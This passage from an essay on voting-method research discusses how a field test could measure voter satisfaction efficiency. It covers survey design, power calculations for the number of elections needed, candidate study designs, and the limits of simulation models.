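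These places also chose to change their voting method. Fargo, St. Louis and Maine all did so after a candidate won a crowded race with a small share of the vote, and an unusual result is usually followed by a more ordinary one under any rules. In a before-and-after comparison, that improvement would look like an effect of the new method. Fargo's switch back to plurality is a useful exception because the state forced it, so it wasn't caused by the city's own dissatisfaction. If Fargo keeps plurality for several elections, its record will be better evidence than that of a city that dropped a method it disliked. Burlington, which repealed instant-runoff voting in 2010 after a disputed race and has since brought it back, is harder to interpret.

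Some places also changed other election rules along with their voting method. Alaska changed its primary at the same time as its general election, and St. Louis dropped party labels from its primary. Either change could affect who runs more than the counting method does. The counting method rarely matters in races with two candidates or a clear leader, so a decade of elections may contain only a handful in which one method could have done better than another.

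The surveys have a different limitation, which is that they measure satisfaction with the voting process. The surveys in Fargo, Alaska and New York asked whether people found the ballot easy and wanted to keep it, and Clark's participants judged the experience of voting. This has almost nothing to do with voter satisfaction efficiency, which depends only on who wins. A voter may find the ballot easy but dislike the mayor who was elected. Measuring satisfaction with the outcome would require asking voters to rate every candidate, including the losers, as Igersheim and colleagues did in 2016.

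## What a field test of simulated satisfaction would need

Voter satisfaction efficiency compares the winner with the best candidate and with one drawn at random, so calculating it for a real election requires voters' ratings of every candidate. National surveys already collect such ratings, and Barbaro and Kurella used surveys from 253 elections to look for cycles. But nearly all the respondents had voted under only one method, so we can't tell from their ratings how they would have voted under another. A field test needs both ratings and real ballots from at least two methods. It also needs enough elections to distinguish a small difference between methods from ordinary variation between elections.

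### Asking about satisfaction

The ratings have to come from a separate question, because the voting method being tested shapes the ballot. If researchers measured satisfaction with score ballots, score voting would get 100% in every election, since it elects the candidate with the highest total score. Voters also adjust their ballots to the method. In Igersheim and colleagues' 2016 survey, respondents gave Bernie Sanders a higher score on the score ballot than when asked how much they honestly wanted him elected.

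Researchers could instead ask everyone how satisfied they would be with each candidate in office, using the same wording for every type of ballot. They should ask before the result is known, because people may think better of someone who has just won. Half the participants could answer before voting and half afterwards, to test whether one task affects the other.

The survey should ask voters about the candidates, not the election. *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (2023) describes an experiment on participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on which city projects to fund. Participants might like a result because it funded projects they had chosen, or because it spread the money fairly. Whether their own projects were funded affected satisfaction more when the rule funded the most popular projects than under the method of equal shares, which gives every voter an equal part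 of the budget. So the rule can change what people mean by "satisfied", while voter satisfaction efficiency covers only how much they like the winner.

Wolk and colleagues defend STAR's six-level ballot by citing questionnaire research, which suggests that more than six or seven options strain respondents. A satisfaction question could use the same scale. With hundreds of answers per election, rounding each one to a whole number hardly affects the average. The scale should be the same everywhere, because in the French trials its length and the use of negative grades affected how people answered.

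Nobody can check whether one person's 4 means the same as another's, but having the same people rate both candidates removes part of this problem. Someone who adds a point to every rating then doesn't change the gap between the candidates. Differences in how widely people spread their ratings still affect the result. Suppose 60 voters give X a 3 and Y a 2, while 40 give X a 0 and Y a 5. Y has the higher total, 320 to 180. If researchers stretch each voter's ratings to fill the 0-to-5 scale, X wins 300 to 200. They should decide beforehand which result is the main test and report both.

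In a document for the Center for Election Science, Quinn assumes that voters' satisfaction with a result is a worthwhile guide to how much good the winner does them in office. A field test could check this by surveying voters again after a year. By then only the winner has a record in office, and ratings of the losers are guesses about what they would have done, so the later survey can't give a reliable efficiency score. Researchers could still use it to compare winners in places that used different voting methods, and to check whether ratings on election night predict satisfaction a year later.

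### How many elections

The sample size that matters in a field test is the number of elections. If a million people rated the candidates in one mayoral election, researchers would know almost exactly how satisfied the city was with the winner, but they would have only one result for each method. The method that did better in that election might have done worse with other candidates.

The two illustrative calculations below use only assumed inputs. Both allow a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none and require an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). These standards give the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the formulas.

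**The same voters try both methods.** Assume that the methods choose different winners in 10% of elections, and that in 65% of those, voters give the first method's winner the higher average rating. Elections in which the methods agree can't show which is better. If the methods were equally good, each would do better in half of the disagreements. The number of disagreements needed to tell 65% from 50% is

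n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.65 × 0.35))² / (0.65 − 0.5)² ≈ 85

The two methods disagree in only one election in ten, so the test needs about 850 elections if the better method wins 65% of the disagreements. If it wins 55%, the test needs about 7,800.

*Comparative Analysis of Counting Methods Using Documented Ranked Preference Elections* (Calia, Conigliari and colleagues, 2023) provides a check on the 10% by recounting 521 single-winner elections under several methods. The rows with Condorcet methods leave out elections that had no Condorcet winner.

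| Methods | Different winners | Elections needed for 85 disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality and Borda count | 10.6% | 800 |
| Plurality and instant-runoff voting | 8.6% | 990 |
| Borda count and Condorcet methods | 5.2% | 1,600 |
| Instant-runoff voting and Condorcet methods | 1.6% | 5,300 |

So 10% is reasonable for comparisons with plurality but much too high for comparing instant-runoff voting with a Condorcet method. *BallotRank* includes 510 ranked-choice elections for American public office from 2004 to 2024, or about 24 a year. At that rate, collecting enough elections for the second row would take about 40 years, and for the last row more than 200. Mantell (2026), in *FairVote news update*, counts only 15 cities, counties and states using ranked-choice voting in the November 2026 elections.

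**Separate places use each method.** Assume that average satisfaction with the winner, on a scale from 0 to 100, varies between elections with a standard deviation of 15 points, and that the true gap between the methods is 2 points. The number of elections needed for each method is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 15² / 2² ≈ 880

Polling more voters in each election barely reduces the number of elections needed. The variance of an election's measured average is 15² + s²/m, where s is the standard deviation of individual ratings and m is the number of people polled. More respondents shrink only the second term. If s is 30 points, the test needs about 920 elections per method with 100 respondents per election, or about 880 with 10,000. The larger polls would require nearly a hundred times as many interviews to eliminate about 40 elections per method.

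Larger polls help somewhat more when the same voters try both methods, because researchers have to judge which of two winners people like better, and the two are often close. In the American Psychological Association's 2007 presidential election, which Calia and colleagues recounted, James Bray won under instant-runoff voting, but another candidate led him on the Borda count by 39,518 points to 39,424. If two winners are 5 points apart in average satisfaction, and the gap between one person's ratings of them has a standard deviation of 50, a poll of 100 people would put the wrong one ahead 16% of the time. The better method would then appear to win 60% of disagreements instead of 65%, and the test would need about 185 disagreements instead of 85. A poll of 1,000 people would almost never put the wrong winner ahead, so there is little reason to poll more.

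The two calculations give similar numbers of elections, but the second assumes a much bigger difference between the methods. If the winners in the first calculation were always 10 points apart when the methods disagreed, the better method's average lead over all elections would be 0.10 × (0.65 − 0.35) × 10 = 0.3 points. Detecting a 0.3-point gap between separate places would take about 39,000 elections per method. Testing both methods on the same voters takes far fewer elections because the candidates and the electorate are identical. But only a comparison of separate places can show whether a method changes who runs and how they campaign.

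A 2-point gap is also large compared with those in the simulations. In the 2016 survey's list of nine candidates, the highest-rated candidate was about 19 points out of 100 above the average one, so 2 points of satisfaction equaled about 10 percentage points of voter satisfaction efficiency. By Equal Vote's figures, the best scores for STAR and instant-runoff voting in Quinn's simulations were about 7 percentage points apart. If other elections were like the one in 2016, detecting a 7-point difference by comparing places that use different methods would take about 2,000 elections per method.

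### Designs that could supply the data

| Design | Do the ballots decide anything? | Can it show effects on candidates and campaigns? | Elections available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel ballots at official elections | No | No | Many, if local elections are included |
| Random assignment to municipalities | Yes | Yes | Few so far |
| Unions and associations | Yes | Partly | Hundreds |
| Online voting platforms | Yes, for small decisions | Hardly | Tens of thousands |
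| Simulations fitted to data | No | Only by assumption | Unlimited, but invented |

The French trials show that parallel ballots are practical. Voter Autrement (2022) set up an experimental polling station in Strasbourg beside two official ones, where 1,909 of 2,347 registered voters cast ballots. PrefLib's *"Voter Autrement" In Situ Experiments in French Presidential Elections* makes ballots from the 2007, 2012 and 2017 trials public. But the trials since 2002 cover only five presidential elections, and adding towns helps little because the candidates are the same in every town.

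Local elections would supply many more contests, and researchers could skip the lopsided ones, in which the method rarely matters. If polls identified half of all contests as safe, the 850 elections would fall to about 425, but the results would apply only to contests without a clear favorite. Baujard and Laslier write in *La participation des citoyens aux expérimentations sur les modes de scrutin* that researchers learned from exchanges with voters at these trials how much people value expressing themselves on a ballot, a benefit that a rating of the winner would not measure.

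In municipal elections, the ballots count and candidates can adapt to the method. A state could ask for volunteer cities and assign each a method by lot. Alternatively, all the cities could eventually switch, in an order decided by lot, so that each could also be compared with itself before the switch. If cities chose when to switch, many would do so after an unusually bad result, which would bias the comparison.

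The second plan needs fewer elections. Suppose each city holds ten elections, and the results of any two in the same city have a correlation of 0.3. If every city keeps one method, the required number of elections per method rises from 880 to about 3,300, because it is multiplied by 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. If each city uses one method for five elections and the other for the rest, the 880 is multiplied by 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, which gives about 620.

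Utah had a temporary program that could have been adapted for a field test. Drutman and Strano report in *Evaluating the Effects of Ranked Choice Voting* that 43 American jurisdictions had used ranked-choice voting in their most recent election as of November 2021. More than 20 of them were Utah cities in the program, which cities chose to join rather than being randomly assigned.

A smaller proposal failed in November 2024, when voters in Oakridge, Oregon, rejected a trial that would have made the city the first in the world to use STAR. KLCC's *Oakridge voters reject 'STAR Voting' proposal* (2024) reports 54% against in early returns. The plan, described in STAR Voting's *Measure No: 20-364*, covered the 2026, 2028 and 2030 elections and included a commitment to release anonymous ballots for independent review. Three election years in one city were too few to measure a gap in satisfaction,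 but the ballots would have shown how people use STAR when the result counts.

A proposal in California is much larger. California Approves' *Approval Voting Primary Measure Filed with California Attorney General* (2026) announces an initiative, submitted in September, to use approval voting in primaries for state offices and Congress. The top two candidates would still advance to the general election. In the June 2026 primary for governor, 61 candidates ran, and the top two won 28% and 24.6% of the vote. The measure would cover about 150 legislative and congressional seats every two years, so California would need about six rounds of primaries to reach 880. Because the whole state would switch at once, researchers could compare it only with its own past or with other states, and they could not rule out other causes of any change.

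Unions and associations can change their rules without asking a legislature, and their membership lists make it easier to survey members again a year later. A union with several hundred branches could randomly assign a voting method to each branch. Some organizations already use newer methods. STAR Voting's *Case Studies* lists a musicians' union, the Independent Party of Oregon's statewide primary, and the Democratic Party of Oregon's election of presidential delegates.

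In the 69 elections that Calia and colleagues took from a collection of mostly trade-union ballots, plurality and instant-runoff voting chose different winners 20% of the time, so about 420 such elections would yield 85 disagreements. Elections in other organizations may yield far fewer. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Unexpected Consensus Among Voting Methods* reports that Regenwetter and colleagues found strong agreement between four methods in the association elections they studied, contrary to pessimistic simulations. Results from even a large test in unions might not apply to a mayoral race contested by parties.

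*VoteLab* (Kunz, Banaie and colleagues, 2023) describes free software for running voting experiments on smartphones, which was tried with four methods and questions about COVID-19. The Condorcet Internet Voting Service has hosted more than 22,000 usable polls. A site of that size could assign methods at random, ask every voter to rate every option, and soon pass 850 elections. However, the groups voting in these polls are small, and cycles and ties are much more common in them than in cities.

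### Whether simulation can stand in for field data

Wolk and colleagues argue that samples of historical elections would be "unacceptably small" and that newly adopted methods would have none. Equal Vote adds that most elections aren't competitive enough to reveal differences between the methods, so even thousands of elections may be too few. It warns that reformers who wait for real elections to prove a method works may face an impossible dilemma. The calculations above mostly support this argument when the aim is to compare total satisfaction directly.

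An unchecked simulation shows only what its assumptions imply. Running it more often reduces the effects of chance but doesn't correct a mistake about how voters think or behave. McCormick (2025), in *Why Mathematicians Love Ranked Choice Voting*, notes that the Institute for Mathematics and Democracy analyzed nearly 4,000 real elections and more than 60 million simulated ones. The large number of simulated elections doesn't make their voters more realistic. In Merrill's spatial models, instant-runoff voting scored anywhere from 40% to 98%, depending on the number of issues and how the candidates were spread out.

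Wolk and colleagues accept that a model should be likely to reproduce past elections. They say their clustered model can reproduce real-world scenarios "as precisely as desired" because it allows any number of clusters. But if a model can fit almost any election, fitting past ones is weak evidence for it. A stronger test is to choose the model's settings using one set of elections, then predict a new set without changing them. In a related check on a single large election, Pearce, Lipman and colleagues (2026), in *Can Statistical Models Capture Mamdani's Success?*, examine how well statistical models fit the ballots from New York City's 2025 Democratic primary.

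McCune and Wilson gave each simulated voter a 35% chance of ranking only one candidate, the median rate in American three-candidate elections without a runaway leader. Calia and colleagues found that this rate varied between elections, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points, so a realistic model should vary it too. Using even a well-chosen average for every election can give misleading results.

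Simulation is still useful, because the winner can be calculated once the voters' utilities and ballots are known. Field data are therefore needed mainly to check those inputs, which can take far fewer elections. For example, Quinn's model predicts a center squeeze in about 9% of elections. If that were right, the chance of seeing none in 32 elections would be 0.91³² ≈ 5%, so 32 comparable elections without one would be evidence against the prediction. Existing ballots suggest a much lower rate, but many of them rank only some of the candidates. A survey that asked voters to rate every candidate would be a fairer test.

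Several other results would count against the simulations, and researchers should commit to them before collecting any data:

- When the methods disagree, voters rate the instant-runoff winner above the STAR or Condorcet winner at least half the time. Wolk and colleagues' results imply the opposite.
- Plurality scores above 90% in contests with five or six serious candidates. Quinn's simulations gave it around 75%.
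- Voters abandon their favorites as often under instant-runoff voting as under plurality. Wolk and colleagues estimated the incentive to do so at 3% and 14% respectively.
- Most STAR voters use only 0s and 5s, which would make STAR work much like approval voting with a runoff. Wolk and colleagues' simulated voters also give intermediate scores.
- Election-night ratings fail to predict satisfaction with the winner a year later. The voter models could still be right, but a high efficiency score would mean much less.

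Researchers could test the predictions about how people fill in ballots by running another trial, with a satisfaction question added, at the next French presidential election, due in spring 2027. Testing the predictions about winners would require hundreds of elections, and no study of that size appears to be planned or running.
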